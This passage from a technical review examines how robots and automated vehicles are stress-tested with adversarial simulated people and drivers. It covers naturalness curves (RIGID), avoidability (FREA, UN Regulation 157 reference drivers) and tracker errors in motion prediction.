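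The area under the curve weights all levels of naturalness equally, although people's behaviour is usually near the top of the scale. If 90 per cent of interactions are ordinary, 8 per cent unusual and 2 per cent bizarre, weighting the harm by those shares gives 0.16 for robot A and 0.31 for robot B, which reverses the ranking. A tester should therefore publish the curve as well as its area.

### Training a simulated person to cause failures

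RIGID, the method of He and colleagues, finds the curve by training simulated people to make the robot fail. It starts with an ordinary simulated person *π*<sub>H</sub> and a robot policy *π*<sub>R</sub> that has learned to help that person. It then trains an altered person *π′*<sub>H</sub> by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The altered person maximises

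$$-R(\pi_R,\pi'_H)\;-\;\lambda\,D(\pi'_H\,\|\,\pi_H)$$

where *R* is the robot's reward and *D* measures how far the altered person's behaviour departs from the ordinary person's. To estimate *D*, RIGID trains a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two apart.

The number *λ* sets the price of unnatural behaviour. At zero, the altered person does whatever harms the robot's performance most. At very high values, the altered person behaves almost exactly like the original. The last three columns below give the value of the objective for three invented behaviours:

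| Behaviour | Harm | Departure *D* | *λ* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.8 | *λ* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flailing | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.50** | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Sudden reach | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.45 | **0.30** | −0.05 |
| Sitting still | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |

As *λ* changes, the search selects flailing, then the sudden reach, then sitting still. But if the sudden reach caused a harm of only 0.4, no value of *λ* would select it, even though it would still be more harmful than sitting still and more natural than flailing. This kind of search can therefore miss some failures of moderate severity, whatever values of *λ* the tester tries.

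Naturalness tends to jump as *λ* rises, because the simulated person switches from one kind of behaviour to another. RIGID therefore starts with widely spaced values of *λ* between 0.00001 and 10, finds the pair between which naturalness changes most, and tries more values between them. For each curve, He and colleagues trained 54 simulated people, which took 648 processor-core hours, and joined the outermost points.

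A point's naturalness is the share of the altered person's behaviour that the discriminator mistakes for the original's. It doesn't measure how likely that behaviour is to occur in use. A score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of all people behave this way, or that anyone does.

### Scratching an itch

In the experiment, a simulated person sits with an itch on the forearm or upper arm, and only that person knows where it is. A robot arm mounted on the seat earns reward for scratching the itch and loses reward for touching the body anywhere else. Each attempt lasts 15 seconds.

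The plain robot policy succeeded almost every time with the person it had trained with. RIGID nevertheless found many failures with naturalness scores between 0.4 and 0.8. He and colleagues then compared that policy with three others that had extra training for robustness:

| Training | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.630 | 1.0 |
| With three different simulated people | 0.584 | 0.83 |
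| PALM, which learns to recognise different kinds of behaviour | 0.668 | 0.95 |
| Plain policy, retrained on failures found by RIGID | 0.473 | 1.0 |

In He and colleagues' figures, PALM has a larger area than plain training and is therefore less robust, although they write that the existing robust methods improve on plain training. Training with three people reduced the area but led to failure in 17 per cent of ordinary attempts.

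These differences may also be partly due to chance. Two plain policies that differed only in their random seed produced different curves, and the search used to trace each curve is also random. With only one area for each method, a gap of 0.04 is weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

The retrained policy's lead is larger. To retrain the policy, He and colleagues picked the most damaging simulated people with naturalness between 0.2 and 0.8 and used them in 15 per cent of the training. The result shows that a robot can learn to handle such behaviour without getting worse at ordinary assistance. It is weaker evidence of general robustness, because they used RIGID both to find the training cases and to test the retrained policy. When they replaced the discriminator with a different statistical measure of similarity, the search found some failures that the discriminator-based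 search had missed. Testing the retrained policy on failures found with that measure would be fairer.

### Did people agree with the curve?

He and colleagues asked eight novices to work with two of the plain policies in virtual reality, after watching a few successful attempts. An expert, one of the researchers, then tried to make the robot collide. All of their behaviour fell below RIGID's curves, meaning that RIGID had found more harmful behaviour that was equally natural. The expert also found the policy with the larger area easier to break, since extending an arm was enough to send the robot into an unstable rotation.

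This is encouraging, but eight people in a short session are unlikely to show much rare behaviour, and one expert will have tried only some of the possible tricks.

Another 15 novices compared behaviour from RIGID with behaviour from the virtual-reality users that had a similar naturalness score. They judged which was closer to a reference recording and saw no large difference. But the recording showed the simulated person, so the study tested whether the score reflects how closely behaviour resembles that person's, not whether real people move that way. The judges also compared still frames, which can't show whether a movement is jerky.

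The discriminator learned what counts as natural from 40 recordings of the simulated person, about ten minutes in total. He et al. acknowledge this limitation and suggest using recordings of real people. The discriminator also has no memory and evaluates each moment separately, so it can miss impossibly fast movements, as can BASAR's check of single poses.

Newer work on robots in close contact with people starts from recordings of real movement. In *Learning Robot Policies for Whole-Body Mobility Assistance via Dynamic Human Motion Generation*, Ban, Nagai and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to help people stand up from a chair and to lift and move them. Six participants provided twelve recordings of 10 to 20 seconds for each task. A second person played the robot's part in the standing task by holding two sticks, while participants interacted with the real robot in the lifting task.

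The discriminator in this work compares pairs of successive body states, so it can penalise an unnatural change from one moment to the next. The simulated person also varies in size, strength and how they perform the movement. The robot learned both tasks in simulation. Early trials of standing assistance on a real robot worked after further training on a little real data.

Ban and colleagues train their simulated person to cooperate rather than to look for failures. A RIGID-style search could use their recordings to define natural behaviour, which would address the main weakness of the itch-scratching experiment. However, the six people recorded can't represent everyone who needs help standing.

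### Guarding only against likely actions

A robot that avoids a person's full reachable set is safe but may hardly be able to move. One that trusts a prediction of where the person will probably go is efficient but unsafe when the prediction is wrong. Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, take a middle course. Their robot uses a model of human behaviour only to discard unlikely actions, and then treats all the remaining ones as equally possible. With *u* for the person's action and *z* for the person's position together with the robot's current beliefs about them, the permitted actions are

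$$\mathcal{U}(z)=\{u: P(u\mid z)\ge\delta\}$$

The robot computes every position the person could reach through a sequence of permitted actions. As it predicts further ahead, it also updates its beliefs for each sequence, because someone who has turned left once is more likely to be heading for a goal on the left.

Suppose a person is walking towards one of two goals, one 45 degrees to the left and the other 45 degrees to the right, and the robot considers them equally likely. In the model of Bansal and colleagues, the person's heading follows a bell curve around the direction of the goal, with a standard deviation of 45 degrees. The probability density straight ahead is about 0.31 per radian. A threshold *δ* of 0.2 allows headings up to about 78 degrees to either side, and a threshold of 0.02 allows up to about 146 degrees.

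In their main example, the person walks straight ahead to a destination that the robot doesn't know about, between the two goals. A predictor that relied on exact probabilities gave too little weight to that path, and the robot collided with the person. The thresholded predictor still counted that path as likely, so the robot kept clear. A later version of the work, *A Robust Control Framework for Human Motion Prediction* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2021), simulated people who walked to a known goal with varying degrees of randomness. The restricted set took up about 45 per cent of the full reachable set, roughly twice as much as the purely probabilistic prediction, and remained accurate even when people moved erratically.

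A tester could use the same rule for failures, counting a collision against the robot only if every action leading to it was likely enough under the model. This has an advantage over RIGID's score because *δ* is a threshold on a probability, but it again relies on a single cut-off. Bansal and colleagues warn that a high threshold makes the set too optimistic, and in the example even the low threshold of 0.02 rules out turning straight round, which any pedestrian might do after forgetting something. Repeating the test with several thresholds would show how much the result depends on the cut-off.

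The method can also calculate how long the robot needs to learn how a person is behaving. In one example, the robot initially assigns a 90 per cent probability to the person wandering at random, when the person is actually walking almost straight. It takes between 3.2 and 11.2 seconds to assign a 90 per cent probability to the correct behaviour, depending on how much the person's path veers. Until then, the robot has to allow for both possibilities.

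### Learning how people drive

Researchers who test automated vehicles have used a similar combination of harm and naturalness. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) first trained a network to imitate drivers from two datasets, NGSIM for motorways and INTERACTION for junctions. They then trained a simulated driver to collide with the vehicle under test, giving it a reward for getting closer, a bonus for a collision, and a small reward for choosing actions close to those of the imitation network.

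The table shows the results of 2,000 simulations, mostly of motorway driving. It compares a driver with ordinary behaviour, one that sought only collisions, and one that sought collisions but was also rewarded for driving naturally.

| Simulated driver | Collisions with the tested vehicle | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | −3.1 to 2.1 | −42 to 41 |
| Seeking collisions | 62.84% | −6.7 to 10.6 | −194 to 180 |
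| Seeking collisions, with naturalness reward | 42.17% | −4.9 to 6.3 | −94 to 91 |

The naturalness reward removed about a third of the collisions and brought the driving closer to normal, but the driving still wasn't feasible. If the steering figures are the angles of the front wheels, the more natural driver still turned them past 90 degrees, more than twice as far as an ordinary car allows. Hao and colleagues set no hard limits on this driver's actions, and a naturalness reward, like the bone-length penalties in attacks on skeletons, penalises violations without ruling them out.

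They also sorted the collisions into ten types and labelled three of them counter-intuitive, including side-on and rear-to-rear collisions. None of these three types occurred with the naturalness reward. That is sensible for a motorway, but cars do hit each other side-on at junctions, and a test that excluded such collisions there would miss a real danger.

Hao and colleagues summarise the benefit as a gain of 44 per cent on NGSIM and 1 per cent on INTERACTION, using a weighted sum of the scores for naturalness and harm. No single pair of weights reproduces all their combined scores. With equal weights, their separate scores give a gain of 43 per cent on NGSIM but a loss of 12 per cent on INTERACTION, so the combined result depends heavily on how much naturalness the tester will give up for more harm. As with the area under RIGID's curve, the separate scores are more useful than the combined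 one.

### Starting from real crashes

Ordinary traffic data contains almost no crashes, so Stoler, Yang and colleagues (*RCG*, 2025) used surveillance videos of accidents. They selected 144 of about 1,000 recordings and used computer vision to extract the approximate paths of 385 road users. They left out poor footage, unavoidable collisions and videos that showed too little of what happened before the accident.

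The study labelled each road user's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, according to whether they made the situation less or more dangerous. Of the 117 unsafe manoeuvres, 83 consisted of carrying on without reacting, 20 were swerves and 14 were braking. A program that checked only speed and acceleration would have classified these drivers and cyclists as entirely normal, because their behaviour was dangerous as a result of what was happening around them.

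Stoler and colleagues used these recordings to teach a network which behaviour is unsafe in context, after training it on a large set of everyday driving. To create a test, their program uses a separate forecaster to generate 32 paths for another vehicle. It keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle and chooses the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

They added this selection step to two existing methods, CAT and SEAL, which choose paths mainly by how close they come to a collision or how sharply they force the ego vehicle to react. They then trained driving agents on the resulting scenes and measured how often the agents completed their routes. The figures are average percentages over seven kinds of test, with four training runs for each method.

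| Training scenes | Success | Crash | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered traffic | 36.1 | 39.0 | 24.9 |
| CAT | 36.8 | 28.5 | 34.7 |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 40.4 | 28.6 | 31.0 |
| SEAL | 39.8 | 31.3 | 28.9 |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 |

The published gain of 9.2 per cent is relative and amounts to three or four percentage points. Crash rates hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from agents staying on the road, probably because they had learned to avoid another vehicle without overreacting. The crash recordings seem to have helped, since the success rate with SEAL was 38.4 per cent without them instead of 42.8.

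The new scenes were also less severe. The average success rate across all tested agents rose from 33.2 per cent in SEAL's scenes to 39.1 per cent when the crash-based step chose the paths. A tester who judged a method only by how many failures it causes would prefer the original SEAL, even though its scenes were less useful for training.

### When rare behaviour looks unnatural

Like a filter for outliers in driving data, a measure of naturalness learned from ordinary behaviour may discard the very failures that matter.

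Suppose a person's arm goes into spasm in one care session out of a thousand. A set of 40 recordings would have a 96 per cent chance of containing no spasms, and a discriminator trained on those recordings would probably reject a spasm as unnatural. But a robot that assists someone ten times a day would encounter three or four spasms a year. The tester would need about 3,000 recordings for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one spasm.

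How researchers prepare their data can make the problem worse. Hao and colleagues dropped any demonstration that ended in a collision and capped their imitation network's braking at 5 metres per second squared, although drivers in near-crashes often brake harder. Ban and colleagues discarded interactions in which the robot did something outside the simulated person's training, because they had not designed the simulated person to recover from it. Their robot therefore learned little about helping someone it had just thrown off balance.

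In RIGID, a failure may lower its own naturalness score. He and colleagues base the score on the robot's pose, velocity and contact forces because, they explain, these features reveal danger in the itch-scratching task. If a person moves normally and the robot hits them, the contact force will differ from anything in the recordings, and the discriminator may rate the person's behaviour as unnatural because of the robot's mistake. Ban and colleagues avoid this by giving their discriminator only the person's movements.

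Crash recordings help because they show what people do when things go wrong. Stoler and colleagues, for example, did not penalise vehicles for leaving the road, since this is common in real crashes. But their 32 candidate paths come from a forecaster trained on ordinary driving. They use the crash data only to choose among those paths, so a manoeuvre that the forecaster never proposes will not appear in the test. Stoler and colleagues also measure realism partly by comparing accelerations with those in ordinary traffic, which makes emergency braking seem less realistic.

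A robot in use can partly compensate for a model of human behaviour that is too narrow. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot monitor how well its model explained a person's recent actions and widen its predictions when the fit was poor. This would help with someone who wanders unpredictably for several seconds, but much less with a spasm, which may be over before the robot has enough evidence that its model is wrong.

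Testers would do better to use naturalness to decide which failures to examine first, and to estimate how often the behaviour occurs from other evidence, such as incident reports, medical records or long-term observation. Whether a behaviour is too rare to matter then depends on how widely people will use the robot and how badly it could hurt them. If a thousand robots each assist someone ten times a day, behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will occur about once every ten days. A failure that often may be acceptable if the robot misses an itch, but not if it strikes someone's head.

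## Could the tested system have avoided the failure?

Suppose a person's arm goes into spasm 20 centimetres from a moving robot, and the hand travels towards it at 2 metres per second. The hand reaches the robot in 0.1 seconds. If the robot needs 0.2 seconds to stop, even the best control policy can't avoid hitting the hand. The movement is feasible and happens to real people, but this test can't distinguish good control policies from bad ones.

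The same problem arises when a car cuts in. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres an hour) and a car doing a steady 15 moves into its lane. With Δ*v* for the speed difference, *t*<sub>R</sub> for the time before braking starts and *a* for the deceleration, the smallest gap at which braking prevents a collision is

$$g_{\min}=\Delta v\,t_R+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2a}$$

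| Response | Delay (s) | Braking (m/s²) | Smallest gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant, at the limit of the tyres | 0 | 9 | 5.6 |
| Fast automated system | 0.3 | 9 | 8.6 |
| Attentive driver | 0.92 | 6 | 17.5 |

If the gap is 5 metres, every system that only brakes will crash. At 12 metres, the fast system avoids the collision and a slow one doesn't, so the test is informative. The gap needed to stop also depends on the weather. On ice, with braking of 1 metre per second squared, even a system that responds instantly needs 50 metres.

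Steering can prevent some collisions that braking can't. At the limit of the tyres, a car takes about 0.67 seconds to move 2 metres sideways, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheel. If the car is closing on an obstacle at 20 metres per second, it needs 13 metres to make that move and 22 metres to brake. At 10 metres per second, braking needs less room than steering. A tester should therefore call a collision unavoidable only after checking braking, steering and whether the next lane was free.

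A tester can still learn something from an unavoidable collision by recording its severity. In the example, with a gap of 4 metres, a car that brakes at once hits the other at a relative speed of 5.3 metres per second, while a car that takes 0.4 seconds to react hits it at the full 10 metres per second.

### Traffic that leaves a way out

Rewarding simulated drivers for natural behaviour doesn't rule out unavoidable collisions, because ordinary drivers sometimes cause them. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by training surrounding vehicles to be dangerous only while the ego vehicle can still escape.

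Their method relies on the ego vehicle's largest feasible region, meaning every state from which some way of driving would avoid a collision. ("Feasible" here describes the ego vehicle's chance of staying safe, not whether another car could carry out its motion.) A danger function *h* is −1 when every other vehicle is more than 10 centimetres away and 18 otherwise. The value of a state *s* is the worst danger that the best possible driving would still meet:

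$$V(s)=\min_{\text{ways of driving}}\;\max_{t}\;h(s_t)$$

If *V* is zero or less, the ego vehicle can still escape.

Chen and colleagues estimate *V* from 300,000 recorded moments of simulated driving. Two driving programs each supplied 100,000 in ordinary traffic, and one of them supplied the other 100,000 while an aggressive vehicle attacked it. One network learns the danger of each action by working backwards from recorded collisions to the moments before them. A second network learns *V* by giving more weight to the least dangerous actions recorded in similar states.

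The estimate can wrongly classify an avoidable collision as unavoidable. Training penalises *V* nine times as heavily for being above an action's danger as for being below it, which pulls *V* most of the way towards the danger of the safest action. Suppose the recordings of one state contain braking, which is safe and has a danger of −1, and another action that crashes at once and has a danger of 18. The correct value is −1, but *V* rises above zero if more than a third of the recorded attempts crashed, even if braking worked every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the region changes with the settings and attribute this mainly to limited data.

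The surrounding vehicle earns reward for reaching a point on the ego vehicle's planned route. Reinforcement learning then strengthens each action according to its advantage *A*, which is how much better it is than the vehicle's average action in that state. With *s′* for the next state, and as long as the vehicles haven't touched, the rule is

$$A=\begin{cases}A_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } V(s)\le 0 \text{ and } V(s')\le 0\\[2pt] V(s)-V(s') & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

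If an action would take *V* from −0.5 to 0.8, its advantage is −1.3 regardless of its reward, so the vehicle learns to avoid it. The published formula has the opposite sign on the lower line, which would encourage the vehicle to trap the ego vehicle. The accompanying text describes the opposite behavior, so the sign is probably a mistake.

### Fewer crashes, but were they avoidable?

Chen and colleagues tested the method at simulated junctions, where a driving program called Expert controlled the ego vehicle. They compared the method with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that used the same reward but didn't account for whether the ego vehicle could escape. FPPO-RS adds a penalty to that reward when the ego vehicle can't escape. KING is an older method that searches for collisions by optimisation. The table gives results for one of the two simulated towns.

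| Surrounding traffic | Collisions | Share of the run-up with no escape | Distance when escape became impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 76.7% | 66.0% | 7.5 m |
| PPO | 37.5% | 35.6% | 10.6 m |
| FPPO-RS | 11.3% | 34.9% | 9.1 m |
| FREA | 5.0% | 31.1% | 6.3 m |

In the other town, the collision rate fell from 30.0 per cent with PPO to 5.7 per cent with FREA. FREA still produced more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic, but fewer than PPO.

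The table is weaker evidence that FREA removed unavoidable collisions specifically. Its last two columns use the same estimate of *V* that FREA used to train its vehicles, which favours FREA. They also cover only the run-up to a crash, and every crash includes a last moment when escape is impossible, even if the ego vehicle caused the crash by braking too late. With PPO, the ego vehicle could on average still have escaped during almost two thirds of the run-up, so many of those crashes may have been failures worth counting.

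PPO's harsh traffic also showed a difference between two driving programs, Expert and PlanT. In the first town, Expert crashed in 36 per cent of runs against PPO and PlanT in 61 per cent. Against FREA, the figures were 4 and 10 per cent. In the other town, they were 40 and 70 per cent against PPO, but 9 and 10 per cent against FREA, which is almost no difference. These figures are for traffic trained against Expert.

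FREA gave more consistent results than PPO. When Chen and colleagues trained the traffic against PlanT instead, PlanT's collision rate in the first town fell from 61 to 45 per cent with PPO, but only from 10 to 9 per cent with FREA. A test is hard to use as a standard if its result depends so much on which car the traffic was trained against.

Unavoidable collisions may do more harm in training, because the car can't learn anything from them. Ego vehicles trained in FREA's traffic crashed in 3 per cent of ordinary runs in the first town, compared with 11 per cent after training in ordinary traffic and 17 per cent after training against PPO. In the other town, all three crashed in about 40 per cent of runs, so the benefit isn't reliable. FREA's vehicles also cross solid lines and drive onto the pavement, because their inputs don't include a map.

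### The driver in the regulation

Regulators ask whether a person could have avoided the collision, a less demanding standard than whether anything could have. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads at up to 130 kilometres an hour. The version in force since January 2023 offers two simulated drivers, which respond only by braking, as guidance on what a "competent and careful" person could prevent.

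| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a cut-in when | the other car's centre is over 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | the two vehicles' movements suggest a collision |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | 7.6 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Jerk as braking builds up | 12.65 m/s³ | 12.65 m/s³ |

Model 2 brakes in proportion to the risk, using at most 4 metres per second squared until a collision becomes imminent. Model 1 goes straight to full braking, which takes 0.6 seconds to build up. With *t*<sub>J</sub> for the build-up time, the smallest gap becomes

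$$g_{\min}=\Delta v\left(t_R+\frac{t_J}{2}\right)+\frac{\Delta v^2}{2a}-\frac{a\,t_J^2}{24}$$

The build-up costs about as much as waiting half that time before braking fully. The last term is only 11 centimetres for model 1.

The regulation also sets an explicit requirement for cut-ins. The system must avoid a slower car that keeps a steady speed if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed difference, exceeds

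$$\frac{\Delta v}{2\times 6}+0.35\ \text{seconds}$$

Multiplying by Δ*v* gives the simple gap formula again, with a 0.35-second delay and braking of 6 metres per second squared. The measurement takes place when the other car's front tyre is 30 centimetres over the lane marking. The car's sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then.

Model 1's delay starts earlier, so comparing the two means accounting for how far the car moves before it reaches the measuring point. In a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.7 metres wide moves about 1.2 metres sideways from the middle to reach that point. It leaves model 1's 0.375-metre zone with about 0.825 metres still to go. The table gives the smallest preventable gap at the measuring point, in metres.

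| Speed difference (m/s) | Explicit requirement | Model 1, other car moving sideways at 1 m/s | Model 1, other car moving sideways at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| 15 | 24.0 | 24.1 | 30.3 |
| 20 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 47.0 |

The two standards give almost the same result for a slow lane change, but model 1 loses several metres in a fast one because its delay stays the same while the other car arrives sooner. At 2 metres per second, the car takes only 0.6 seconds to move from the middle of its lane to the measuring point, so the explicit requirement wouldn't apply.

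The regulation requires the system to avoid any collision that it can avoid safely without causing another, which should include some that the simulated drivers can't prevent. A tester should therefore record both whether the reference driver would have crashed and whether the tested car could physically have avoided the collision.

### Putting numbers on "foreseeable" and "preventable"

De Gelder and Op den Camp estimated both terms from 63 hours of driving by 20 experienced drivers on a fixed route. To decide what is foreseeable, they choose a threshold *ε*, the number of times per hour that a car may meet something outside the foreseeable range. If a type of scenario occurs *n* times an hour and a share *P* of cases lies within the range, then

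$$n(1-P)=\varepsilon$$

The recordings contain 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 an hour. With a threshold of 0.1 per hour, the range must cover 97.9 per cent of them. One such range includes gaps down to 3.14 metres and cars travelling at 70 per cent of the ego vehicle's speed or more. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 per hour extends the range to gaps as small as 0.9 metres and cars as slow as 10 per cent of the ego vehicle's speed.

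Even the lower threshold is too high for a large fleet. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would meet about 100 cut-ins outside the range every day. But a lower threshold would need proportionally more data, and de Gelder and Op den Camp estimate that a threshold of 0.01 already needs about 100 hours, which is more than they had.

To judge whether a collision was preventable, they simulate a driver whose reaction time varies around an average of 0.92 seconds and who brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. They repeat each scenario with different reaction times and call the collision preventable if the driver avoids it in at least half the runs. This is a generous definition of what a person can prevent. In the opening example, a driver with the average reaction time needs a gap of 17.5 metres, but one who takes 1.48 seconds, two standard deviations longer, needs 23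 metres.

The simulated driver crashes too often to be a convincing benchmark. It has an estimated 0.21 per cent chance of colliding at each cut-in and 0.08 per cent each time the car ahead slows down, which happens 20.6 times an hour. Together these imply a crash about every 40 hours. The SHRP 2 study of everyday driving recorded one crash of any kind in about 3,600 trips, or one in 900 hours even if trips lasted only 15 minutes. Either the simulated driver drives too poorly, perhaps because it can't steer away, or the estimated mix of scenarios contains too many extreme cases.

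De Gelder and Op den Camp also suggest comparing a system's overall crash rate with the simulated driver's for each type of scenario. This would allow a system to crash in some cases that a person would handle, provided it avoided enough crashes in other cases to compensate. They leave open whether the public would accept that.

### Do the reference drivers brake like people?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested the regulation's two models on 38 near-crashes from SHRP 2 in which a car cut in abruptly. The study removed the real driver's braking from each recording, kept the car at a constant speed and used each model to determine when to brake. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash.

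Model 1 braked in 34 events, a median of half a second later than the real drivers, and crashed in three. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay is most dangerous. Model 1 also does not brake until the time to collision falls below 2 seconds, so by the gap formula it would hit any car more than about 26 metres per second slower than itself, however much room it had.

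Model 2 never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers. In five events it was more than 2 seconds earlier, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. Olleja and colleagues conclude that model 1 isn't competent and careful, and that model 2 may be too sensitive to small sideways movements.

The crash comparison favours the real drivers because the sample contains only events in which they avoided a collision. The sample also leaves out drivers who swerved or were distracted. Still, a model of a careful driver shouldn't crash where ordinary people didn't. Two thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues expect that group to detect hazards more slowly. The evidence against model 1 is fairly strong for sudden cut-ins, but 38 events can't show how either model performs more generally.

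Because of these errors, a tester who uses model 1 as the benchmark may excuse a system for a crash that a person would have avoided, and one who uses model 2 may blame a system for a crash that no person could have prevented. The two medians are 1.2 seconds apart, which amounts to 12 metres of gap at a speed difference of 10 metres per second.

### The 2026 regulation

The new UN regulation on fully automated driving extends the comparison with a competent human driver well beyond lane keeping, but it isn't yet in force. In June 2026, UN News expected it to take effect in about a month. According to a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), however, the draft, provisionally numbered 185, went out to the participating countries on 30 July, and they have six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

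Manufacturers will have to show that their virtual test tools are credible and report on how their vehicles perform after release. In 2026, it was still being discussed how they should apply the human comparison. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that each manufacturer explain its own approach, which could be based on a reference driver or on the system's behaviour. If regulators accept this, two manufacturers could classify the same collision differently. Manufacturers should at least have to publish their reference driver's delay and braking, and test it on real near-crashes as Olleja and colleagues did.

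### It depends when the test starts

A collision that is unavoidable at the last moment may have been easy to avoid five seconds earlier. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a queue at 30 metres per second while the queue moves at 10, and a car pulls out 15 metres ahead. The ego vehicle needs a gap of at least 22 metres to brake in time, so without room to swerve it will crash. If it had slowed to 20 metres per second as it approached the queue, even a system with a 0.3-second delay would have needed only 8.6 metres. It could have slowed to that speed over five seconds by braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared.

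A test that begins when the car pulls out therefore does not penalize the ego vehicle for driving too fast. FREA may even reward speeding by exposing a fast ego vehicle to less aggressive traffic than one driven carefully. Chen and colleagues show that the region with no escape grows as the ego vehicle speeds up, and their traffic learns to back off whenever the ego vehicle enters that region.

UN Regulation 157 partly answers this objection by requiring anticipatory behaviour, such as adjusting early to a car that may cut in. But Olleja and colleagues point out that a reference driver built to anticipate may brake when a careful person would see no reason to slow down. If a car drifts slightly within its lane and swerves out two seconds later, Model 2 may avoid the crash because it had already braked for the drift.

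Almost any collision is avoidable if the car drives slowly enough, so starting the test earlier isn't enough to determine whether the system could reasonably have avoided the failure. Someone also has to decide how much caution is reasonable, as designers already do when they choose assumptions under IEEE 2846.

A fairer test would begin several seconds before the conflict and let both the tested system and the reference driver choose their own speeds. For each crash, the tester would report the last moment at which braking or steering could have prevented it and the car's speed at that moment. If a careful driver would have been going more slowly, the crash should count against the system even if nothing could have prevented it after that moment.

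## When can an impossible motion still reach the system?

An automated vehicle's sensors can indicate that a parked car turned round in a tenth of a second, even though this is impossible. A predictor receives a track, which is an estimate of where an object has been, and errors in that estimate can make the object appear to jump. Such errors are the main exception to the case for kinematic limits. An alteration that represents a sensor error only has to be one that the sensors and tracking software could produce, even if nobody could drive it.

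The recorded future also stays correct, because the real car still follows it. But a test of detection and prediction together has to match each detected object to a recorded one, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of motion prediction. If the detector misplaces a car, the test may score the forecast against a different car's future.

### From sensor to prediction

In each frame, a detector estimates the position, size and heading of every object it finds. A tracker matches these detections to existing tracks, smooths the result and passes it to the predictor. *RealTraj* (2024) notes that most pedestrian forecasters are trained and tested without these stages, on error-free tracks.

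| Error | Where it arises | Effect of the tracker's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random jitter in position | Detection | Reduces it |
| Object missed for a few frames | Detection | Fills the gap by extrapolating |
| Steady offset or slow drift | Detection | Lets it through |
| False object | Detection | Removes it if it is brief |
| Two objects swapped | Tracking | May turn the jump into a smooth swerve |

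Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which compares each measured position with the one expected from the object's earlier motion. In a simple version, with *r* for the measured position minus the expected one,

$$\hat x=x_{\text{expected}}+\alpha r\qquad\qquad \hat v=v_{\text{previous}}+\beta\,\frac{r}{\Delta t}$$

Suppose *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.1, and a car travels at a steady 10 metres per second, sampled every tenth of a second. If one measurement is 20 centimetres too far forward, the filter moves the estimated position by 8 centimetres and raises the estimated speed by 0.2 metres per second. The constant-speed forecaster then has an ADE of 0.21 metres over twelve steps, compared with 1.5 metres without the filter.

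If the same error recurs in every frame, the filter offers little protection. By the fourth frame, the estimated position has moved by the full 20 centimetres. The filter also lags behind real changes. During prolonged braking at 9 metres per second squared, its speed estimate settles about 3 metres per second too high.

False objects can persist for the same reason. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) gives an example in which a tracker treats repeated false detections as independent and so calculates a 99.8 per cent probability that the object exists. Leaving out the tracker isn't an easy solution. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) concludes that careful tracking considerably improves prediction, although models without it may perform better when the tracker is noisy.

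### How much error does a filter leave?

The newest measurements come from *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (Da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026), which tested three pedestrian forecasters on the output of a real tracker for two sets of surveillance video. The table shows the average displacement error, in metres, of the best of 20 predictions. The first two result columns are for forecasters trained on clean tracks. The last is for forecasters trained on simulated tracker errors, with guidance from a model given the clean tracks.

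| Video and forecaster | Raw tracks | Kalman-filtered tracks | Trained for tracker errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Town Centre, VISTA | 1.57 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Oxford Town Centre, MART | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Oxford Town Centre, SingularTrajectory | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| VIRAT, VISTA | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| VIRAT, MART | 1.09 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| VIRAT, SingularTrajectory | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.43 |

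Filtering reduced the error by 6 to 56 per cent, and training for tracker errors reduced it further in every case. The forecasts on raw tracks could also be badly overconfident. On the Oxford video, VISTA's predicted regions should have contained the person 95 per cent of the time but did so only 26 per cent of the time, so a planner that relied on them would leave people too little room.

Real tracker errors tend to persist from one frame to the next, which affects how a tester should simulate them. When Da Silva Martins and colleagues trained VISTA with persistent simulated errors, its forecast error on the Oxford video was 0.64 metres, compared with 0.92 metres when the simulated errors were independent. The other two forecasters improved by less.

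Persistent errors are also harder to recognise as impossible motion. If a share *ρ* of each error carries over to the next frame, and the errors have a standard deviation of *σ*, the resulting error in acceleration has a standard deviation of

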